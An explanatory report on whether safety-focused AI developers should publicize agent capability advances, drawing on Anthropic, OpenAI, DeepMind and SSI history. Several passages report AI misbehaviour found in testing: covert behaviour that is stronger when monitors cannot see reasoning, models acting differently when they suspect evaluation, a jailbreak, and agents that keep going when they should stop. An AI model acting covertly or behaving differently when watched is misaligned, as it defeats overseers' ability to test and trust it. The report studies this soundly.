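# Should safety-focused AI developers publicize capability advances in agentic products?

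## What does a developer reveal when it announces an agentic product?

An agentic product, or agent, is an AI model combined with software that lets it take many steps towards a goal, such as writing and running code or operating a computer. This software, called the scaffold, gives the model tools, a memory and a loop in which to act. For example, when a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug, the model asks to open a file and the scaffold returns the text. The model then writes a change, and the scaffold runs the tests and returns the errors. This repeats until the tests pass or the budget runs out. In larger set-ups, a lead agent splits up the job and starts subagents to work on the parts.

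Some companies that sell the most capable agents say they build AI to make it less dangerous. This report calls a developer safety-focused if it builds frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) and gives reducing AI's risks as a main reason for doing so. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the clearest case. OpenAI gave similar reasons when it started, and people disagree about how well the label still fits. Because the definition is based on stated reasons, a company can meet it and still behave badly.

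A safety-focused developer's product launch brings in customers and money and informs the public about what AI can now do. But it may also add to race dynamics, the pressure on competing developers to move faster or spend less on safety because others might get ahead. Some of the content may also be an information hazard, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a risk that arises from spreading true information. This problem is separate from hype, because an accurate announcement can do this kind of harm, perhaps more than an exaggerated one.

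### Building, releasing and publicizing

A developer makes three decisions about a capability: whether to build it, whether to release it by letting outsiders use the system, and whether to publicize it by telling people about it. People who argue about AI publicity often treat these as one decision. A developer has to build a capability before releasing it, but can otherwise make each decision separately.

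A company can build a model without announcing it. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report*, a periodic assessment of the danger from its models, covers unreleased models and revealed one of them to the public as "Model 2". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz treated the model's existence as a revelation and thought it was probably the best in the world.

A developer can also publicize a capability without releasing it. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that a team of Claude agents had formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. The agents ran on an internal research model that customers could not use. In a bigger example, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026 but gave it to only a handful of organizations, and a public version followed less than three months later, according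 to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

Releasing a product without publicity is harder to keep up. Claude Fable 5.2 was available to selected parties for some time before its launch in November 2026, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026). But testers talk, and the more of them there are, the sooner word spreads.

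Separating the decisions to build, release and publicize an agent changes which one is to blame for a given effect. The same TechCrunch report mentioned a finding by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that internal models were speeding up Anthropic's own AI progress roughly twofold, with many uncertainties. That speed-up comes from building the models, and Anthropic would have it even if it never published anything again. If a criminal uses an agent to break into a hospital's network, the main cause is the agent's release. Publicity is to blame when a rival's board reads about the agent and doubles the research budget.

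### What different readers learn

A capability disclosure is any public statement of what a system can do, such as a benchmark score (a result on a standard test), a demonstration, or a technical report. Its effect depends on what it contains and who reads it.

| What the developer discloses | Rival | Investor | Customer | Government | Safety researcher | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| That something is possible | Which goals are worth pursuing | Which markets may open | What to plan for | What may need rules | Which dangers to study now | Which attacks are worth trying |
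| How well it works | The score to beat | Who leads, and by how much | Whether to switch supplier | How fast capability is rising | Where capability outruns safeguards | Which model suits which job |
| How it was done | A recipe | Whether others can copy the lead | How to set up agents | Which inputs to track | Where the method could fail | A recipe to run on other models |
| Access to the system | Outputs to study or train on | Whether the product is real | Whether it works on their own tasks | Whether safeguards hold | Results of independent tests | A tool, and safeguards to probe |
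| Commercial success | That buyers exist | Likely returns | Whether the supplier will last | How much the economy relies on it | How strong the pressure to ship is | Which software is everywhere |
| Forecasts | The developer's timetable | A growth story | Whether to wait | How long there is to prepare | Which problems come first | How long defences will lag |
| Dangers found | Faults to look for at home | Possible liability | What not to delegate | Grounds to step in | Failures to reproduce | Weak points |

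A statement that something is possible can help a rival even if it contains no method. How much it helps depends on how much the rival doubted it beforehand. If engineers elsewhere were unsure whether a team of agents could work on one problem for eleven days without going astray, a true report of success settles whether it is worth trying. If they already expected it, they learn almost nothing from the report. This is also the hardest kind of disclosure to avoid, because a score, a price list and a safety warning all imply that the capability exists.

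Developers disclose less about their methods, at least for the model itself. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 without disclosing its parameter count (roughly, the model's size), architecture, training data or training methods, as DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* noted.

The table includes access, though it is not strictly a statement, because people learn more from using a system than from reading about it. A rival can train its own model on the system's answers, which is known as distillation, or use the system for its own research. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic added countermeasures to Fable 5 against rivals using it for frontier training work. Governments also react to access. Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government forced Anthropic to make the model unavailable because of a jailbreak, a way round its safeguards, as Mowshowitz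 recounts in a companion post on the model's capabilities. Someone had to use the model to find that weakness, since a launch post could not have revealed it. Anthropic later restored the model.

News of commercial success may influence a rival more than a benchmark result does, even though it has no technical content, because it shows that people will pay for the product. Warnings can also encourage misuse. News that a model can find flaws in software gives banks a reason to patch their systems, but it also gives thieves a reason to subscribe.

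### Why agents are a special case

An outsider who hears that a chatbot has improved usually cannot match it without training a better model, which takes a great deal of money and computing power. An agent's results also depend on its scaffold, which is ordinary software. A competent team can read a description of the scaffold and try the idea on a model it already has.

The September account of the Fermat proof shows how much a developer may reveal. Anthropic keeps the size of its models secret, but it named the planning system, Prove2Me, and said that the scaffold was built on Claude Code, its coding agent. It explained that theorem statements and proofs were kept in separate files, which made checking faster and cheaper, and that each statement had a description in ordinary language so that agents could find and reuse it. It also reported that the job took about six billion output tokens,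 the word fragments a model writes, over a little under two weeks.

It is less certain how much such a description would help a rival. *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that in November, Fable 5.2 did the same job in 30 hours with 1,000 agents working in parallel, nearly nine times faster than the earlier project, which took 11 days. But the model was also newer, so those two figures aren't enough to work out how much of the gain came from the parallel agents. An older model in the same scaffold might get most of the benefit, or its thousand agents might interfere with one another. Announcing agents poses a special danger only to the extent that the scaffold also helps other models.

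### The Fable 5.2 announcement

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong restrictions on cybersecurity and biology. Organizations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. Anthropic published a launch post, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), along with a product page and a system card. A system card reports a model's capabilities, tests and known risks.

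Anthropic's launch post opens by saying that, in testing before release, the models designed three working electronic devices from scratch and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. Deutscher described another demonstration, in which an engineer asked Fable 5.2 for an operating system and 1,000 agents finished one in about eight days. It runs on a laptop and can connect to a network. A rival may find the number of agents and the eight days more useful than the operating system, since they give a rough idea of how many agents can work together and for how long.

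Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, devotes much of its space to scores comparing the model with its predecessor and competitors on 14 benchmarks. On FrontierSWE v2, a test of coding agents, Fable 5.2 scored 69.9%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 65.5% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 61.2%. Rivals can see from these scores where they trail, by how much, and where they lead. Gemini, for example, scored 53.9% on a test of business workflows, ahead of Fable's 51.4%. For a government worried about jobs, the more striking figure is the score on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of paid remote work, which rose from 17.9% for Fable 5.1 to 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Some of the comparisons are uneven, because on one coding test Anthropic ran Fable at extra-high effort and listed Gemini at medium effort, and on one of the cybersecurity tests each company's models faced different tasks.

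Anthropic reveals less about its methods, and most of what it does reveal concerns agents. It presents Fable 5.2 as its strongest lead agent, able to coordinate more than a thousand subagents and to check its work on long runs by building controls and flagging results that do not reproduce. This hints at the design but gives less detail than the Fermat account. The training summary in the system card adds little, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful difference between it and earlier summaries.

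The announcement also opened access, at prices a fifth below those of Fable 5.1. Anthropic now charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The price cut is weak evidence about commercial success, because it could reflect lower running costs or pressure from competitors, and an outsider cannot tell which. The new models suspect more often than any recent predecessor that they are being evaluated, which makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic forecast that this problem for safety testing would get worse, writing in a passage reproduced by Slashdot that "we expect this challenge to grow".

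Developers disclose most of the dangers in the system card, where they are hard to separate from advertisement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, the predecessor of Mythos 5.2, begins by presenting the model as the company's most capable and as an advance in coding and problem-solving. The 5.2 card also mixes disclosure with promotion. In one biology exercise, which Mowshowitz quotes, 13 of 16 participants working on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the submissions would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, against 8.4 for Opus 5.5, a cheaper Anthropic model. Such results can attract investors but also encourage attackers. Anyone who sees only these headline numbers will overrate the model, because no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility and Anthropic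 described persistent failures of judgement.

The card includes a similar finding about deception. On several tests, Mythos 5.2 showed "stronger covert capabilities than prior Claude models", particularly when a monitor could not see its reasoning, although Anthropic judged the absolute level low. Safety researchers need this information, but anyone hoping to turn an agent against its owner can also learn from it that hidden reasoning helps.

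Readers of a system card mostly have to rely on the developer's own measurements, so gaps in them matter. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from a research centre at the Norwegian institute Simula, reviews that card for transparency and verifiability without testing the models themselves. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes a similar complaint about the 5.2 card. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts, awareness of being tested appeared to shape a real choice by the model, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, but it gave little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed or by how much. Researchers therefore have reason to trust the safety tests less, but they can't tell how much less.

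One of Mowshowitz's complaints is more relevant to governments. Anthropic's safety framework, its published rules on which safeguards it needs at each level of capability, sets thresholds for biological danger. He agreed that the model had not crossed the next one, but wanted to know what result would have counted as crossing it. He rejected outright the company's judgement on a threshold for autonomy, because METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by up to 3. The card gives officials many measurements but little idea of how close the model is to the thresholds.

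### Compared with what?

The better way to judge an announcement is to compare what happened after it with what would have happened had the developer stayed silent, holding the other two decisions fixed. Rivals released better agents, investors put in more money, and a ministry opened an inquiry, but much of that might have happened without the announcement. For Fable 5.2, silence means that Anthropic still builds and sells the model but does not talk about it.

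If a rival would have tried thousand-agent teams in March 2027 but tries them in January after reading about Anthropic's, the announcement sped the rival up by two months. If the rival was already running such teams, the announcement didn't speed it up, however soon afterward the rival launched its own. The same reasoning applies to benefits. If a warning prompts a government to act in January, its benefit is limited to the time before officials would have heard of the danger anyway from METR, users or a leak.

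On this test, many of the scores in the November launch look fairly unimportant, because paying customers could have run public benchmarks on Fable 5.2 within days. Only Anthropic had the internal demonstrations, the biology exercise and the 43% figure, so silence would have kept those from the world. The demonstrations are probably most useful to rivals, and the test results to governments and safety researchers, so a developer could publish one without the other. Nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had said nothing, and estimating it requires finding out what rivals already knew and were planning, which companies rarely publish.

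## How have safety-focused developers handled publicity since 2019?

Developers that worry about AI's risks have tried holding back models, methods and announcements, though rarely all three at once. OpenAI announced a model in 2019 but withheld most of it. Anthropic trained its first Claude in 2022 and delayed its release, but by 2026 it was advertising its agents with tables that included competitors' scores. Some of the same people were involved throughout. Dario and Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who went on to co-found Anthropic, helped write OpenAI's 2019 announcement, as did Ilya Sutskever, who later started a laboratory that had no products.

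### OpenAI and GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a page or more of coherent text. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described the company's fear that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. OpenAI released only a small version, with 117 million parameters, and withheld the full version of 1.5 billion parameters, the dataset and the training code. It called this an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

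OpenAI restricted GPT-2's release far more than its publicity. It published a technical paper, writing samples and a table in which GPT-2 beat the previous record on all ten measures. It also said that GPT-2 was a direct scale-up of an earlier model, with more than ten times the parameters and data. For a rival, that was probably the most useful fact in the announcement, because it meant that much of the improvement came from size. A well-funded laboratory therefore knew roughly how to build a similar model, even though spammers couldn't get the full version of GPT-2. OpenAI accepted that some researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many did so at first.

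In May 2019 OpenAI adopted "staged release", which meant releasing progressively larger versions of a model over time and studying the effects of each. It published a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters and shared the larger ones with outside partners working on AI and security. By August OpenAI thought staged release and sharing with partners would probably become a foundation of responsible publication in AI.

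OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2 in November, when it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its partners at Cornell University had asked people how credible they found the model's text. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10, and a version half its size scored 6.72. OpenAI took the small gap as a reason to go ahead. Other partners, at the Middlebury Institute, had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. The lack of strong evidence of misuse is hard to interpret, since the danger may have been small, the delay may have helped, or misuse may have gone unseen. Other groups had released larger models since August, so by the end of the delay OpenAI was holding back something that people could get elsewhere.

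The caution also attracted attention. In MIT Technology Review, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, questioned "all the fanfare."

OpenAI later moved towards releasing models and learning from their use. It opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, and about two years later it wrote that deployment had taught it far more about misuse than research alone could have. Meanwhile, it published less about its methods. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size and design, citing both competition and safety.

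In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* linked the company's original caution over GPT-2 to a belief that AI would arrive in one sudden jump, which would make it sensible to treat weak systems as if they were dangerous. The company now expected gradual progress and concluded that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, a co-author of the 2019 announcement and later OpenAI's head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting history. He argued that GPT-2's staged release had already followed the gradual approach that OpenAI now presented as a replacement for its earlier caution.

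The 2019 posts mostly support Brundage. From May onwards, OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps and published what it learned. But in the February post it gave no plan to release the larger versions and promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months, so its later description fits those first three months fairly well. Learning from deployment is an argument for releasing a system, and a company could accept it without publicizing its advances much, by launching each model with a short notice and no benchmark table.

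### Anthropic holds back Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of deploying it publicly. It disclosed this on 8 March 2023 in *Core views on AI safety*, where it explained that it had since begun deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

Anthropic held Claude back in the summer of 2022, which let OpenAI reach the public first with ChatGPT on 30 November. If Anthropic had released Claude that summer, it might have started the chatbot boom itself. Since ChatGPT started the boom anyway, Anthropic's restraint delayed it by perhaps half a year at most, and not at all if Claude would have drawn little notice.

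In the same post, Anthropic said it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also aimed to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities", even when it published no method. This is an unusually clear statement that a demonstration alone can speed up rivals.

Under this policy, Anthropic still published what it called alignment capabilities, meaning techniques for making models more helpful, honest and harmless. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It makes a model easier to control and also easier to sell, so rivals could learn commercially useful methods from Anthropic even though it was trying not to help them. People in AI safety argued over whether this work had really been safety research,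 and Anthropic thought it had.

Anthropic also wrote that it had to avoid accelerating dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave careful researchers working on outdated systems. It gave no rule for weighing these risks against each other. In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, leaned towards staying at the frontier. He said Anthropic could work with weaker models if the cost became too high, but he doubted that it would learn much from them. He thought the trade-offs of staying at the frontier were positive on balance, partly because of what he called a race to the top, in which rivals copy good safety practices.

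Anthropic held Claude back in 2022 because it was so far ahead of public models. That reason no longer applies once others catch up, and *Core views* left open what Anthropic would do if it pulled ahead again.

### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

On 4 March 2024 Anthropic launched Claude 3 and said the model set new industry benchmarks. This surprised some people who had invested in the company or defended it to others, because they believed it had promised not to release a model that meaningfully advanced the state of the art.

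Nobody in the dispute has produced a written promise. The closest is the sentence in *Core views* about not wishing to speed up progress, but it describes a preference. In an early podcast interview, Amodei also said that Anthropic should not build models far bigger than other companies' or try to "ramp up excitement or hype about giant models". Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the safety framework it adopted in September 2023, tied the training and release of stronger models to safeguards but did not require the company to stay behind its competitors. By contrast, a leaked pitch to investors predicted that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

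The evidence that Anthropic promised not to advance the frontier comes from people's recollections of private conversations. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, got the impression from talking to Amodei that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, recalled a conversation with Amodei in late October 2022. As he understood it, Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but release only second-best ones, and would wait for somebody else to move first. A critic of the company has reported second-hand that Nishad Singh, another early investor, had the same impression.

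People at Anthropic remember it differently. One employee said that, before joining, he had understood the strategy as thinking carefully about when to release models, with no rule against advancing the state of the art. Others told a critic that staying behind had for a while been a de facto priority but never an explicit commitment. When asked in 2024, the company reportedly said that it had no policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art, and that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond it at launch.

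Branwen's version would remove part of the apparent contradiction with the pitch to investors, because the company could have pitched training the best model while promising to release only its second-best. Still, investors seem unlikely to have put in billions on the understanding that the company would never sell its better product. The first two generations of Claude were weaker than GPT-4, which is consistent with a policy of staying behind but also with the company simply being behind.

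Observers also disagreed about whether Claude 3 advanced the frontier at all. Understanding AI's *Claude 3* reported that Opus, the largest version, scored 86.8% on a broad test of knowledge, against 86.4% for GPT-4, and its own tests suggested that the model was as good as Anthropic claimed. But Anthropic had mostly compared Opus with the original GPT-4, released a year earlier, and acknowledged in a footnote that a newer version had higher reported scores. One commenter compiled the available results and found the newer GPT-4 ahead of Opus on every benchmark where both had scores. Opus did much better than the original GPT-4 on a set of very hard science questions, but the newer version had not been tested on them. Later that month, Opus took first place in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and Slashdot reported an independent researcher's view that the best available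 models came from a company other than OpenAI for the first time.

Claude 3's advance was real but small, and the publicity made it seem larger. One critic argued that Anthropic had misled people either way, because if Claude 3 was ahead, the company had done what it had implied it would not do, and if it wasn't, the launch claims were wrong. That argument is slightly too simple, since a model can be ahead on some tasks and behind on others. Still, OpenAI had to respond to headlines about losing its lead, whether or not every benchmark justified them.

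Anthropic's defenders say that people in AI safety mistook a stated intention for a promise and relied too heavily on one line in a blog post. That criticism is fair for anyone who relied on the blog post alone, but weaker for people who separately heard the same thing from the chief executive and were deciding whether to give the company money or support. It seems most likely that Amodei described a real intention in 2022 and his listeners took it as firmer than he meant, although the evidence can't rule out a broken promise. Anthropic benefited from that impression and did little to correct it. In announcing Claude 3, the company gave a different rationale, that being at the frontier was "the most effective way to steer its trajectory towards positive societal outcomes", without explaining what had happened to its earlier reluctance.

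### Marketing agents

Anthropic gave agents more and more space in its next launch announcements. In June 2024 it reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved 64% of the problems in an internal coding test, against 38% for Claude 3 Opus. Each problem required the model to read an open-source codebase and fix a bug or add a feature. Anthropic also said that the new model fell short of the fourfold increase in effective compute (training effort, adjusted for better methods) at which the RSP required its full set of safety tests. A reader objected that a near-doubling in a skill so relevant to autonomous AI should have triggered the tests anyway.

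On 22 October 2024, Anthropic released computer use in public beta. The model viewed screenshots, then moved the cursor, clicked and typed. Anthropic presented the feature as a first among frontier models and reported a score of 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, compared with 7.8% for the next-best system. It also warned that the feature was clumsy and made many mistakes. On safety, it argued that people should encounter the problems of computer-using agents while the models were still too weak to do great harm. This argument is close to OpenAI's case for learning from deployment and far from Anthropic's reasons for delaying Claude's release in 2022.

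Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, an agent that programmers run from the command line, in February 2025. It made the product generally available that May, together with Claude Opus 4, which it called the world's best coding model. In June, its engineers described how they had built a research system with a lead agent and subagents, and reported that it beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. Their post also gave practical advice on writing instructions and dividing up work, the kind of scaffold detail that rivals can reuse.

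In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic publicized the Fermat proof and then the operating system built by Fable 5.2's agents. In 2023 the company had specifically said that it should be careful with demonstrations of this kind. It has published no test for deciding which demonstrations would speed up rivals too much, though it may well have thought carefully about each one. Its earlier reluctance now shows mainly in how little it reveals about training its models.

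OpenAI has publicized an agent's failures as well as its successes. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), it described a model it had trained for long tasks and given to a limited group of its staff. The model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access, then built new tests and better monitoring before restoring limited use. It took the episode as support for releasing systems gradually. In the post, OpenAI warned other developers about agents that keep going when they should stop, and also made it known that it had a model worth using on long, difficult problems.

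### DeepMind publishes less

Google DeepMind became known for research papers as much as for products, and its founders took the risks of advanced AI seriously from early on. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, describes a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. In Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), one researcher could not imagine the company publishing the transformer papers today. Those papers introduced the design behind nearly all current language models.

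DeepMind reportedly restricted its research to stop competitors from benefiting. This may affect a race in much the same way as restrictions motivated by safety, since rivals can't copy a method they never see. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reported a complaint that the rules would slow AI down. Anthropic had hoped for roughly that result when it kept its own capabilities research private.

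A company's motive affects which papers it holds back. DeepMind's new process also made it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in Google's products, according to reporting that Nolan summarizes. A developer trying to reduce risk would want to publish most of that work, perhaps after fixing the weaknesses. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies so its teams could keep contributing.

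A laboratory that publishes less may also lose staff. The data company Zeki found that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's researchers suggested that the publication rules had made DeepMind less attractive. This can only be part of the explanation, because staff also mentioned low morale, lucrative offers from rivals and the attraction of shares in companies about to go public. Moreover, Anthropic, which is not known for publishing its capabilities research, was the most popular destination, taking a quarter of those who left in the past year.

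Google publicizes its products at least as much as before. When it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, it claimed the model beat competitors by "meaningful margins" on industry benchmarks, but it took three weeks to publish a six-page model card, a document similar to a system card, according to Fortune (2025). Google had earlier promised at an international summit to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks. In May 2026 it unveiled Gemini 3.5 Pro at its annual conference and said it would ship the next month, then missed that date and another in mid-July, according to Fortune (2026). The announcement gave rivals advance notice of Google's plans before outside safety researchers had a model to examine.

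### A laboratory with nothing to sell

Sutskever took the opposite course in June 2024, when he founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The founders said the company would have one goal and one product, a safe AI far more capable than people, and that this would protect its work from short-term commercial pressure. It would not sell chatbots or coding agents before then, so it had no product launches to promote.

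Investors backed the plan anyway. By April 2025 they had reportedly valued the company at $32 billion, although it had shown no model to the public. A company can evidently raise money for frontier research without publicizing capabilities, but few founders could do so without a reputation like Sutskever's, which came from years of published work, including GPT-2.

A laboratory that says little keeps its methods from rivals, at least until staff leave, as Gross did for Meta in 2025. But outsiders cannot judge whether its work is safe or how far along it is. A company that sells agents at least exposes them to customers, who find faults and complain about them.

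By November 2025, Sutskever had moved some way from the original plan. He told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that he now placed more importance on deploying AI gradually and in advance, partly because people struggle to grasp what powerful AI would mean until they see it. He had not ruled out going straight to superintelligence, and his company still had no product on the market.

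## Do announcements of agent capabilities speed up rival developers?

Announcements of agent capabilities probably do speed up rival developers, but mainly when outsiders cannot yet use what is announced. Once an agent is on sale, rivals can buy and study it, and losing customers to it probably worries them more than a launch post. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that the race to the top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz replied, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. Neither passage distinguishes between what Anthropic builds, what it sells and what it announces, and the effect of keeping quiet depends on which of these its rivals react to.

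### Hearing that something works

An announcement can save a rival time by showing which approach works. Suppose a company's engineers have ten ideas for keeping a long-running agent on track, think them equally promising, and need a month to test each. If exactly one works, they will take five and a half months on average to find it. If they read that a competitor has succeeded with one of these ideas, they need only one month to test it. But if they have already narrowed the list to two, the news saves them only about two weeks on average. A rich company can test all ten at once, and then the news saves it computing power but hardly any time.

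Outsiders can sometimes guess a developer's method just from learning of the result. OpenAI once added a feature that let GPT insert text into the middle of a passage. The feature was surprising because GPT models write from left to right and normally can't see what comes after a gap. An outside researcher guessed that OpenAI had rearranged its training documents, moving the middle paragraph to the end and putting a marker just before it, so that the model read both sides of the gap before filling it. OpenAI later published much the same method. Other results depend on methods that are harder to guess. News of such a result may prompt hundreds of clever people to look for the method, but they could look for a long time without finding it.

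A rival can learn from publicity or a leak that a goal is reachable and roughly how to reach it, even without a product release. Anthropic's account of the Fermat proof gave its competitors both kinds of information while customers still had no access to the model. Staying silent would have made the most difference in this case, because outsiders could not have found out by using a product.

### Showing that people will pay

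A demonstration may show that an agent works, but proving demand requires releasing and selling it. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, attribute much of that growth to coding and agentic tasks. They also judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models that anyone can download, can do many of the same tasks. Rivals could see the demand from Anthropic's revenue, so they hardly needed a launch announcement to decide where to assign their engineers.

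Anthropic couldn't have hidden its success by staying quiet. Ramp, which handles companies' expenses, tracks how much its customers spend on different AI models. OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose, can see which models they spend money on. Competitors and investors can follow these figures.

### Pressure to release sooner

When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, critics called it bad for "race dynamics". One defender of the launch thought this phrase combined several claims and set out to test them separately. The claims were that OpenAI might do less safety testing before its next release, shift people and computing power from safety to capabilities, or learn something technical from Claude 3. The last would speed OpenAI up without making it more careless.

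The worry about testing is that a developer hurrying to answer a rival will test less. If OpenAI releases its next model three months early, it has to shorten the main training run, the fine-tuning afterwards, the safety tests or the product tests. Because the model also has to beat Claude 3, OpenAI is unlikely to skimp on either kind of training, so it would probably cut testing. The defender thought OpenAI probably wouldn't hurry, but feared that if it did, it might get used to cutting tests and still be doing so when its models became dangerous. On the other hand, a badly tested model might embarrass the company into testing the next one properly.

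OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, 70 days after Anthropic launched Claude 3, and the Washington Post later reported that staff had squeezed the safety tests into about a week to meet the date. Claude 3 is only one possible cause of the rush, because Google's annual conference opened on 14 May and OpenAI had an obvious reason to launch before it. The episode supports the general claim that competition can reduce safety testing, but it is poor evidence that Anthropic's launch did so.

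The claim about resources looked weak at first. Safety researchers have different skills and motives from the people who build stronger models, so a company can't easily turn one team into the other. The defender also assumed that outsiders would hear about it if OpenAI took computing power away from its safety team. Two months later, in May 2024, Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's team working on control of superhuman AI, resigned and said the team had struggled to get computing power. But the shortage probably began before Claude 3 came out, because OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of its computing power in July 2023 and, by Fortune's account, never delivered it.

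The defender guessed that OpenAI had nothing technical to learn from Claude 3, and that at worst the release sped OpenAI up by about three months. Only people inside OpenAI could check this. The guess seems reasonable because Claude 3's lead was so small, but for the same reason it is weak evidence about a launch with a large lead. The defender expected OpenAI would have reacted more strongly if Anthropic had released a model as good as whatever OpenAI would have had ready by January 2025. OpenAI might then have put much more of its future money into capabilities and tried harder to hire Anthropic's staff.

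Anthropic itself came under competitive pressure in September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the 3rd. On the 12th, Amodei published an essay calling on developers to slow down. A week later, Reuters, citing three people, reported that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter Astra's momentum. The Straits Times reported that Astra by then accounted for about 13% of the business spending on AI that Ramp tracks, compared with about 8% for Claude Fable. In the previous week, OpenRouter's users had also spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in more than two and a half years.

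This may mean, as some people think, that Anthropic was considering an earlier release a week after its chief executive had asked everyone to slow down. But Reuters gave no original date, so outsiders can't tell how much sooner the launch would have come, if at all. Reuters also didn't report any plan to cut tests, and one of the sources said Anthropic was evaluating the model's safety as part of the decision. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June, Fable 5.1 84 days later on 1 September, and Fable 5.2 after another 69 days. The second interval was somewhat shorter, but two intervals aren't enough to show why.

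In this case, the pressure came mostly from customers, and OpenAI had to release a product to win them. If it had launched Astra with a one-line notice, businesses would have taken longer to hear about and try the product. Publicity speeds up this kind of pressure, but a good product will create it even without publicity.

### Staff who change employers

Employees can carry knowledge to a rival even if their old company never announces or releases anything. An engineer who has spent a year on an agent's scaffold knows which ideas failed, and companies rarely publish that. The researchers who left Google DeepMind for Anthropic presumably took a lot of know-how with them, even if they kept every document confidential.

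Publicity still has some effect on how knowledge moves between developers through hiring. A celebrated agent makes its builders more attractive to recruiters, and naming the team tells recruiters whom to approach. But publicity also helps the developer hire, so the net flow of knowledge could go either way.

### Copying through the product

In distillation, a rival trains its own model on an agent's outputs. This requires the agent to be released, but it requires no publicity beyond the fact that the product exists.

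Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to further train an Alibaba model. In February 2026, researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan described a similar method for agents. They had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several agents on programming problems, then used the plans to help train a smaller model to do the coordinating. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because a team pays for an expensive answer once and can reuse it many times.

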